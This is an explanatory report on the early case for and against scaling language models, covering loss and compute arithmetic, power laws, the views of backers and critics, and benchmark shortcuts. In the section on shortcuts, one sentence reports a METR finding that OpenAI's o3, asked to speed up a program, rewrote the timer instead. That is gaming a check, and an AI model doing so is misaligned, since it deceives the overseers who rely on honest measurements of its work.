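# The evidence behind the early bets on scaling language models, from GPT-2 to Chinchilla

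## Language-model terms and a timeline, 2017 to 2022

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Between 2018 and 2020, the largest well-known models grew from about 100 million adjustable numbers to 175 billion. OpenAI, then a small artificial-intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, and a few other organisations paid for that growth because they expected that increasing size, data and compute alone would make a language model much more useful. This report calls that expectation the scaling bet. When these organisations committed to it, what could they have tested, and what did they have to believe without testing?

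*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of the period, as an experiment to test whether language models would keep improving with size. GPT-2 had shown fairly steady improvement over roughly one order of magnitude of size, and a more rigorous OpenAI study had then confirmed the pattern. GPT-3 extended the trend line by what the paper calls "another two orders of magnitude". Readers need a few technical terms to judge how much of a gamble that was.

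### Next-token prediction, loss and perplexity

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this billions of times. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, gives the reason for expecting more than fluent prose from this training: varied web text contains scattered demonstrations of many tasks, such as translation and question answering, so a model that learns to predict the text gets some practice at those tasks.

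Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually occurred. For a whole text, it is the average of these values, in units called nats. For example, if a model gives the four tokens in "It rained all night" probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, their losses are 3.91, 2.30, 1.39 and 0.69 nats, and the loss for the text is their average, 2.07 nats.

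Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is about 8, so the model did as well as one that assigned equal probability to eight possible tokens at every step. If a better model doubled the probability of "rained" to 0.20 and changed nothing else, the loss would fall to 1.90 and the perplexity to about 6.7.

A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's tokenizer would have a loss of 10.8 nats. No model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. On the Penn Tree Bank, an old standard test, the record perplexity was 46.5 before GPT-2 lowered it to 35.8 and GPT-3 lowered it to 20.5. The corresponding losses are 3.84, 3.58 and 3.02 nats. Brown and colleagues used this test for GPT-3 because its text predates the modern internet, whereas GPT-3's training data already contained much of the text in several other tests.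 Losses per token can be compared fairly only between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's parameters (N) are its adjustable numbers. In the designs discussed here, most of them sit in a stack of near-identical layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates the number of parameters in these layers as 12 × the number of layers × the square of the model's width. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 173.9 billion. The tables that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words add about 0.6 billion, for a total of 174.6 billion, usually rounded to 175 billion.

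Papers differ on whether N includes the embedding tables. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because models of different depths then fell on a single trend, while Brown and colleagues counted all parameters. The choice changes N by less than half a per cent for GPT-3, but the tables make up nearly a third of the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 125 million parameters. The convention therefore matters a good deal when fitting a trend to small models.

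Training tokens (D) are the tokens a model processes during training. Their number can differ from the size of the dataset. OpenAI assembled about 499 billion tokens for GPT-3 but processed 300 billion, sampling more heavily from the sources it thought were better. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web crawl. Writers sometimes give the 499 billion figure as GPT-3's training total, as Li does in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the cloud company Lambda.

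Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, and a simple rule estimates it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so four more. The rule leaves out the comparison of tokens with one another, which usually accounts for less than 10% of the total in models of this kind.

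For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Training compute is often measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so one such machine would have needed about ten years to train it.

Since C depends on the product of N and D, the same compute budget can train very different models. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model from Facebook, has 355 million parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. A 2.7-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 series was trained on 300 billion. Brown and colleagues estimate that both used around 50 petaflop/s-days of compute, though RoBERTa-Large processed some 5,600 tokens per parameter and the GPT-3 series model about 113. The full GPT-3 processed 1.7 tokens per parameter. The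 compute-optimal allocation is the split between N and D that yields the lowest loss for a given budget.

### Power laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of N, D or C. In the work that preceded GPT-3 the formula was a power law, which for compute looks like this:

L = (k / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, k is a constant and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. Taking logarithms gives log L = α log k − α log C, which is a straight line with slope −α. Papers therefore plot these results on logarithmic axes, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by ten. A straight line on these axes means that every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage.

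The exponent α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. If α were 0.5, four times the compute would halve the loss. Kaplan and colleagues estimated 0.050 for well-allocated compute, so a tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.89. Starting from a loss of 3.00 nats, ten times the compute gives 2.67, a hundred times gives 2.38 and a thousand times gives 2.12. A 10% reduction takes about eight times the compute, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times, or roughly a million.

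If the trend holds, the gains are predictable, and a developer can work out how much compute the next one will take. But each gain is smaller in nats than the last and requires a multiple of all the compute used before it. Adding parameters follows a similar pattern. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, doubling the parameter count N, with ample data, lowers the loss by about 5%. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on what a model with the lower loss can do, which the formula doesn't predict.

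### The models and papers in order

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a network for machine translation on which all the models below are based. Many earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. The Transformer dropped that recurrence and relied on attention, a mechanism that relates all positions in a text to one another. Training could therefore run in parallel across many processors, and it took significantly less time.

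OpenAI's GPT-1 and Google's BERT, both from 2018, were Transformers trained in two stages. The first was pretraining on plain text, where BERT learned to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. The second was fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one task, usually thousands of them. With GPT-2, OpenAI tried skipping fine-tuning and giving the model only the task itself, which is called the zero-shot setting. GPT-3 added the few-shot setting, in which the prompt includes worked examples, typically 10 to 100, and the model's parameters don't change.

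The sizes of GPT-1 and Megatron-LM below are the rounded figures in the GPT-3 paper (Brown and colleagues), and the size of Turing-NLG comes from Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* (2020). The figures for Gopher and Chinchilla, two models from Google's sister company DeepMind, come from the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Token counts come from the GPT-3 and Chinchilla papers, except in the row for the scaling-law study. A dash means that neither paper gives a token count for that model.

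| Date | Model or paper | Organisation | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | Google | (translation model) | – | – |
| 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | about 100 million | – | – |
| 2018 | BERT-Large | Google | 355 million | 250 billion | about 700 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | – (40 GB of text) | – |
| 2019 | Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | about 8 billion | – | – |
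| Late 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | 1 trillion | about 90 |
| January 2020 | *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* | OpenAI | 768 to 1.5 billion, many models | datasets of 22 million to 23 billion | varied |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | – | – |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
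| March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Three other companies trained the record-size models between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so by early 2020 OpenAI was not alone in thinking size worth paying for. The step to GPT-3 was still a large one, about ten times Turing-NLG. And parameter counts overstate how steadily everything grew: T5 processed more than three times as many tokens as GPT-3 did, with one-sixteenth of the parameters. (Because T5 uses only about half its parameters on any one token, the factor of 6 becomes 3 in its case, and by that count GPT-3 took nearly ten times T5's compute.)

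### Five claims inside the scaling bet

"Bigger will be better" combines several claims that could have failed separately. Only some of them could be checked in advance, meaning tested for a small fraction of the cost of the training run that the answer would inform.

The most basic claim is that loss keeps falling as models grow, and small models can test this directly. Going by the compute figures that Brown and colleagues list, the five smallest GPT-3 models, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, together took about 108 petaflop/s-days, or 3% of what the full model took. Their results are enough to fit a trend line, but don't guarantee that it continues for another factor of 66 in size. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their own data, but they acknowledged that the trend had to level off eventually and that they had no solid theory of when their fits could be trusted.

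The next claim is that lower loss brings useful abilities. This claim matters most, commercially and scientifically, because a low loss has little value in itself. In February 2019 OpenAI hypothesized that performance on tasks such as summarization would rise with more compute and data. Eleven months later Kaplan and colleagues still listed the link between loss and performance on language tasks as something to investigate. They added that a smooth loss curve might hide what look like abrupt changes in capability, which would make small models a poor guide to large ones.

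Building a model as large as GPT-3 was also an engineering challenge. Li calculated that its 175 billion parameters, at four bytes each, would fill 700 gigabytes, when the single graphics processor (the kind of chip used for this work) with the most memory held 48. So OpenAI had to split the model across many processors and keep them synchronized for the whole run. It also had little opportunity to repeat the training. A bug in the software meant to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data let some through, and when the team found out, it judged retraining too expensive.

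Li estimated that a single GPT-3 training run cost $4.6 million, using the lowest cloud price Li could find and an assumed speed for each processor. This outsider's estimate covers only processor time and excludes salaries, failed runs and the smaller models. An organisation deciding in 2020 whether to continue also had to consider whether someone would fund the next improvement, because at an exponent of 0.050, each further improvement of the same proportion multiplies the cost.

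The last claim is that the budget is well divided between parameters and tokens. Unlike the others, this claim can be false and the bet can still succeed, because a model with a poor split may still be far better than anything before it, even if it is worse than its budget allowed. That is roughly what happened. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher using the same compute, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. The best split also depends on what the developer wants to minimize. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of people to use its model has a reason to train a smaller one for longer, because a smaller model costs less to run.

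## The case for scaling, as its backers made it

Backers of scaling gave three main reasons for it. First, general methods that use more computation had beaten specialised ones in other fields. Second, training a bigger network for longer on more data had already improved results in speech recognition, games and robotics. Third, a program can't predict text very well without learning something about its subject. These were reasons to train a very general predictor on a very large amount of text, and to expect it to do more than predict text better.

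Claims about how much scaling would achieve ranged from weak to strong. The weak claim is that larger models will predict text better. The strong claim is that scale is most of what general intelligence needs. It got its usual name from *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020), prompted by GPT-3. Branwen defines it as the idea that once researchers have a design they can apply fairly uniformly and keep enlarging, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on varied data. A position between the two is that lower loss brings some useful abilities, which could make GPT-3 worth its price whether or not scale leads to general intelligence.

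Many of the best-known statements of the case date from after GPT-3's success, so their timing matters. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalls that researchers scoffed at GPT-3 in May 2020 and claimed half a year later that they had predicted it all along. Branwen is a partisan, but his warning about hindsight applies equally to the recollections of people who turned out to be right.

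### General methods had won before

Rich Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and fourteen months before GPT-3. He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually work best, by a large margin. He argued that researchers like to build their own knowledge of a field into their programs, which helps at first, but then the gains level off. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake those programs.

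Sutton gives four cases. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. The same pattern followed in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks with very few built-in assumptions about images replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

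Sutton's examples are real outcomes, but applying them to GPT-3 is an argument by analogy. He doesn't discuss large language models, and his closest remark is that statistics and computation gradually took over language processing. Chess and Go have rules that determine who won, while next-token training includes no test of whether a passage is true or useful. Sutton also chose his examples knowing how they had turned out, and he doesn't count how many general methods received more computation and still failed.

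Sutton's argument also differs from OpenAI's in timing. He reasons from computation getting cheaper over decades, which is as much a reason to wait as to spend. OpenAI proposed to increase the computation it used much faster than the price was falling.

Sutton himself seems not to have drawn OpenAI's conclusion. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), host Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Sutton the year before, describes him as sceptical of language models. Patel tentatively paraphrases him as saying that a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and compute to learn to use a spreadsheet.

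### The same recipe in speech, games and robotics

Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020 and now heads the AI company Anthropic, traces his view of scaling to experiments. All of his accounts cited here date from after GPT-3. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), he recalls joining a group at Baidu, the Chinese search company, whose task was to build the best speech recogniser it could. He had plenty of data and processors, so he tried obvious changes such as adding layers, training for longer and using new data with fewer repeats. He saw very consistent patterns and at first assumed they were specific to speech.

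Shortly before OpenAI started, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean the pattern was general. He says he saw it again between 2014 and 2017 in robotics and in Dota, a competitive video game.

This part of the case is empirical, though the evidence was informal. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Amodei concedes that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days". An impression that scaling helps isn't enough to establish how much it helps or where the gains stop. That required measured curves, and OpenAI published its own for language models only in January 2020.

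Amodei wrote the idea up in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017. As he described it in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview of 2026, the memo held that clever new techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a lot:

- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data, which must also cover a broad range
- the length of training
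- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token
- two conditions to do with keeping the numbers inside the network stable during training, which he lists as the sixth and seventh

It covered robotics and game-playing as well as language, and Amodei considers it basically the same hypothesis as Sutton's. (He also says that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. He may have seen it inside the company before then, or one of the dates is off.)

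A theory with seven conditions is hard to refute, because when it seems to fail, its supporters can nearly always find a condition that wasn't met. Many people took robotics as a counterexample, and Amodei answered that robots lacked data and that the usual pattern held within the data available. He may well have been right, but because this kind of answer is so easy to give, a failure in one field is only weak evidence against the theory.

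The list is easier to test by supplying a missing ingredient and seeing whether results improve. Amodei gives breadth of data as an example. As he remembers it, GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of literary text, and getting better at that text didn't help it much with other kinds. Generalisation came with GPT-2, which was trained on varied web pages.

### What it takes to predict text

The argument about prediction is specific to language and is the most ambitious part of the case. Amodei's 2023 version gives two examples. To continue "two plus two equals" correctly, a model has to have learned the answer. To continue a story in which Mary puts an object in a room and Chuck removes it while she is away, it has to keep track of what Mary believes. Text contains many such passages, so a model that keeps getting better at prediction should have to learn arithmetic, how to track people's beliefs,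 and much else.

Branwen works through the same argument using loss per character, measured in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). Branwen's figures are rough and come from watching small character-level models train.

| Loss, bits per character | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every character is equally likely |
| about 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
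| under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| about 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | Human performance |

A model makes large early gains without understanding the text, but its later gains are tiny. Branwen gives the example of a sentence about a woman named Janelle who eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that can't link the name to the pronoun has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only about 0.014 bits per character, though any reader would notice the mistake. Calling a character dead ten sentences after calling him alive adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Branwen concludes that the last fractions of the loss contain most of what people mean by intelligence, and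 that it would be hard to deny that a model understands if it can predict every text as well as a person.

Even if this argument is right, it shows only that a model must understand if its loss gets low enough. It doesn't show that training will reach that loss at an affordable cost. Branwen calls the argument "logically impeccable" but, for this reason, never found it convincing. Learning logic from text might take more text than exists. The models might be too small by many orders of magnitude, need a different design, or use all their capacity to memorise facts.

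The same arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt scaling. If understanding pronouns improves prediction by only 0.014 bits per character, training pushes the model only weakly towards learning it. Amodei said in 2023 that if scaling ever hit a wall for no visible reason, he would suspect that the training signal for the surface of the text was overwhelming the signal for rare, essential tokens.

### The sentiment neuron

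One early OpenAI experiment, published three years before GPT-3, bore directly on whether prediction produces understanding. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. The network was recurrent, like many before the Transformer, with a single layer of 4,096 units and roughly 80 million parameters. Training took a month on four graphics processors and covered the data once.

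The team then fed the 4,096 values that the network held after reading a text into a linear classifier, and trained only the classifier on labelled examples. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier reached 91.8% accuracy, against a previous best of 90.2% from a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), one version needed only 11 labelled examples to match an earlier network trained on 6,920, and 232 to match the previous best.

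The classifier was not using most of the units, and when the researchers looked into why, they found that one unit tracked sentiment almost by itself. On a set of longer film reviews from the website IMDB, a simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value, the network wrote favourable reviews, and at a negative value it wrote mostly unfavourable ones.

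OpenAI said that its researchers were very surprised and believed the effect to be a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step, though this belief was a conjecture. The researchers had picked training text that resembled the task, and the network did worse on tests that were less like reviews. On a test of how closely two sentences are related in meaning, its scores correlated at 0.79 with human judgements, against 0.86 for an earlier model trained on books.

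More labels didn't help much either. On 598,000 Yelp reviews, accuracy rose only a little over one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.22%, below the 95.64% of a linear classifier using short word sequences. Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling" and a stumbling point for scaling.

Sentiment is also a favourable case. Whether a reviewer liked the product affects word choice throughout a review, so a network that tracks it lowers its loss considerably, whereas Mary's beliefs about the object in the room affect perhaps one word. Radford and colleagues also report sentiment results for only one size of network, having used smaller ones just to choose the design. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prediction can produce a useful internal summary of meaning after a month of training on four processors, but it provides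 no evidence that the summary gets better with size, which OpenAI said only "may" happen.

GPT-1 convinced Amodei, because a little fine-tuning could adapt it to many different tasks. He remembers thinking that a good language model was "halfway to everywhere".

### How firmly the backers held the strong claim

The most direct record of Sutskever's views before GPT-3 is a set of emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), published during OpenAI's legal dispute with Musk, its former co-chair. OpenAI chose which emails to release, but hindsight can't have affected their wording. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that AI was out of reach "because we lack key ideas", and that large clusters of processors helped but mattered less. By June 2017, when the Dota project was using thousands of processor cores, he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments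 quickly. In July he wrote that neural networks had been right all along but had needed modern hardware to work. He added that cleverness can't make up for a slow computer, just as it can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

Sutskever wrote in the same July email that several key ideas were still missing, including how to carry learning from one task to another and how to adapt to unfamiliar situations, so he was not quite making the strong claim. He expected researchers to find the right algorithm by experimenting with far more compute, using programs that competed in simulated worlds. He didn't mention predicting text as the route. His view was close to the one that Branwen later attributed to OpenAI's rival DeepMind and called the "weak scaling hypothesis": researchers must still invent the right algorithms, and compute is the tool for finding them. Sutskever also forecast,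 wrongly, that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

Two years later his view had changed. Branwen quotes him as saying in the summer of 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." Amodei was less sure, and recalled in 2026 that scaling had looked to him like "a 50/50 thing" in 2019. In some interviews he has dated his conviction to the years from 2014 to 2017, but he told the investment firm a16z that it came with GPT-2 in 2019. These accounts are consistent if he started with a general hunch and became confident about language models later. The 50% figure is probably the most trustworthy, since someone trying to appear farsighted would have picked a higher one.

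Branwen wrote in 2020 that Sutskever, Amodei and others at OpenAI believed the scaling hypothesis and that DeepMind and Google Brain did not. Branwen was an outsider and inferred this from what each laboratory published and how it behaved. Branwen also argued that OpenAI had reason to act on the hypothesis without being certain of it, because a small laboratory could never beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach and so had little to lose by trying another. By that reasoning, a 50% chance of being right would have been more than enough to justify the attempt.

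Even Branwen, who was sympathetic to scaling, had expected the gains to start falling off before 100 billion parameters, and knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively what GPT-3 would do. Scaling's success also did not explain why it worked. Amodei said in 2023 that it was still "almost entirely an empirical fact". His best guess was that language contains a long, smooth tail of ever rarer patterns and that larger models capture more of it. When he repeated this guess in 2024, he called it pure speculation.

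Even the strong claim's backers were not sure of it after GPT-3. Amodei recalls wondering in 2020 whether adding reinforcement learning (training by reward) would be more efficient than continuing to enlarge the model. Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that next-token prediction would go very far but was quite likely not the final form of general AI. Their views have since diverged. Amodei said in 2026 that he still holds the hypothesis of his 2017 memo and now sees the same scaling in reinforcement learning. In the 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

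## The case against scaling, as its critics made it

The best-known critics of 2019 and 2020 mostly accepted that larger models would predict text better, but they doubted that better prediction would achieve much or that anyone could afford to improve it enough. Some of them made predictions that a later model could refute: that networks score well by exploiting flaws in the tests, that they will never have stable knowledge without an explicit model of the world, and that rising costs will soon stop models from growing. Other objections concerned what should count as success. Critics asked whether a skill is intelligence if the developer produced it by supplying enough data, whether a machine that needs a thousand times as much language as a child encounters shows anything about how people learn, and whether a system that has only ever seen text can understand it. Benchmark scores can't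 settle these questions, though the critics who raised them sometimes added details that others could check.

### Shortcuts in the tests

In 2019, researchers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model on one part of a dataset and tested it on the rest. If the people who wrote the examples left accidental patterns in them, both parts contain them, and a model can score well by learning these patterns instead of the task.

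One test seemed safe from this. It gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, and the model has to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, concluded that a program couldn't solve it just by looking at which words or phrases occur.

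BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) then removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the two assumptions to choose between. There was no longer an argument to assess, but BERT still reached 71%, because the wording of the assumptions often indicated the right answer. For example, when "not" appeared in only one of them, that one was right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao next added a copy of every test example with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that no verbal cue favored either answer. BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance.

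McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, went further and predicted the shortcuts before testing for them. They studied inference, where a model decides whether a premise implies a second sentence. They suspected that models only check whether the second sentence reuses words from the premise. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs built from 30 templates, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of them.

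| Shortcut: accept the second sentence if... | Premise | Second sentence, wrongly accepted | BERT's accuracy on such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| its words form an unbroken run in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% |

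Guessing would have scored 50%. The same model scored 84% on the standard test for the dataset it had trained on, and at least 95% on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts work. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and were about equally accurate whether or not the shortcuts worked, so they were not using them. Three linguists averaged 97%.

These results are strong evidence about BERT after fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about what larger networks can learn. The standard training set contained 2,158 examples that fitted the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples, equal to about 8% of the original set, BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on every type. When they left some types out of the additions, BERT still failed completely on some of those. A network that received each sentence's grammatical structure as input also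 did poorly, scoring 14% or less on all three kinds of difficult pair.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* replied to the critics in 2020. Branwen agreed that networks learn shortcuts first, but argued that shortcuts stop working once the data is varied enough. A network can memorise thousands of sums but not every sum on the internet, so at some point doing arithmetic becomes the simplest way to predict the text. The same year, Lifu Tu and colleagues found that larger pretrained models did better on HANS only because they learned more from the few counterexamples in their training data, and that the advantage disappeared without them. That fits Branwen's account but also shows its limit, since scale helps when the data includes cases where the shortcut fails.

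GPT-3's few-shot setting removed the fine-tuning step, and with it this source of shortcuts. The general worry still applies to models built since BERT, because developers still train them against imperfect measures. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that when OpenAI's o3 was told to make a program run faster, in one case it rewrote the timer instead.

### Stable knowledge and reasoning

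Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the founder of Robust.AI, made the most public case against GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He granted that the model wrote fluently, stayed on topic and sometimes got facts right, such as that someone who grew up in Athens probably speaks Greek. But it couldn't keep track of even simple events. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, it gave the total as five. It also predicted that someone who grew up in Hamburg would speak fluent English. It scored about 20.6% on Marcus's pilot benchmark.

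Marcus was also answering Sutskever, who had told *The New Yorker* that perfect prediction of the next word would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that comprehension means interpreting what has happened, and that people constantly understand sentences they could never have predicted. Shakespeare's audience, for example, didn't expect him to compare someone to a summer's day. This shows that understanding doesn't require perfect prediction, but it isn't evidence against Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would require understanding.

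A month later, Marcus (2020) predicted in *The Next Decade in AI* that systems that don't reason over detailed, structured models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2". For example, when people read that someone left clothes at the dry cleaner's and hasn't collected them, they update a mental record of where the clothes are, but GPT-2 put them at "my mom's house". Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning. He also argued against Sutton that the successes cited in *The Bitter Lesson* came from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended.

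Marcus's clearest illustration of the underlying weakness is a small network that learns to copy binary numbers. If all the training examples are even, their last digit is always 0. Given 1111, a person who has seen that the task is copying writes 1111, but the network typically writes 1110 because it was never trained to put a 1 in the last place. Marcus took this as a sign that such networks learn to handle inputs within the range of their training examples but don't learn the general rule.

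In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) repeated the objection against GPT-3 that August. They said their prompts were not a representative sample. They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those the game handled sensibly. Prompts chosen this way can show that failures exist, but not how common they are or whether they are becoming rarer.

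The blogger Scott Alexander pressed that second point in 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he described a cycle in which a critic lists trivial tasks that a model fails, a bigger model does them, and the critic finds slightly less trivial ones. In a reply quoted in the same blog's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given example right, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

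By then the two sides were arguing about different things. If "resembling GPT-2" means losing count of frogs and trophies, larger models refuted the forecast within a few years. If it means lacking an internal model of the world, a model's answers, right or wrong, are only indirect evidence. Looking inside the network gives more direct evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked one of their models for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. So a network can represent an unstated fact and use it in a later step without anyone building that in, which Marcus had thought very unlikely. However, the researchers' method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they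 tried, and one chain of two facts is far from the detailed world model he had in mind. His complaint about reliability has held up better. Sutskever's 2025 remark that models generalise much worse than people is close to what Marcus was saying in 2020.

### Cost and energy

Emma Strubell and colleagues (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated that training BERT once emitted about as much carbon dioxide as one passenger's share of a flight across the United States. Their most quoted figure, about 626,000 pounds, or roughly the lifetime emissions of five cars, was for an automated search through thousands of network designs. Roy Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, objected to research that gained accuracy by using more computation, which they called Red AI. They pointed out that roughly linear gains required exponentially more computation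 and that the expense shut out most universities. They wanted papers to report the number of operations used, so that efficiency would count as a result.

Both papers questioned what scaling was worth and who would be able to take part, and better models wouldn't resolve those questions. Neither predicted that scaling would fail. Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, did predict a limit, because of cost. He told *Wired* in December 2019 that the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold a year and had reached seven figures. He said it couldn't reach nine or ten figures because nobody could afford that, so the field would "hit the wall". But he said in the same interview that deep learning tends to work better as it grows.

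Branwen answered in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that researchers were judging the cost by the wrong standard. GPT-3 cost about $5 million, which was extraordinary for machine learning but small for a government or a large company. Making it a hundred times bigger would cost at most a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. He added that it is easier to make something efficient once it exists.

Pesenti was right that costs couldn't keep rising tenfold a year, which would have taken them from millions of dollars in 2019 to billions in 2022. But he set the limit on spending too low. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, a nine-figure sum. The five-car estimate was also wrong. In 2021, David Patterson and colleagues at Google calculated that it was about 88 times too high for the search as Google had actually run it, partly because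 Strubell's team had misunderstood how the search worked. However, Patterson's team also put emissions from GPT-3, a later model, at 552 tonnes, nearly twice the figure Strubell's team had given.

### Skill that data can buy

François Chollet, an engineer at Google, objected to how the whole field of AI measured progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because a developer can "buy" any amount of skill with built-in knowledge or training data. Playing chess well is evidence of general intelligence in a person, who needed it to learn the game, but not in a program that reached the same level another way.

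Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores a vast number of game situations with a good move for each. In a new situation, the program uses the move for the most similar stored one. With enough data it will play any video game well, but its ability to generalise never improves because it is fixed by the rule for judging similarity. Chollet thought the deep learning of 2019 was much like this. OpenAI's Dota program had trained on 45,000 years of play and beaten top professionals, but within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

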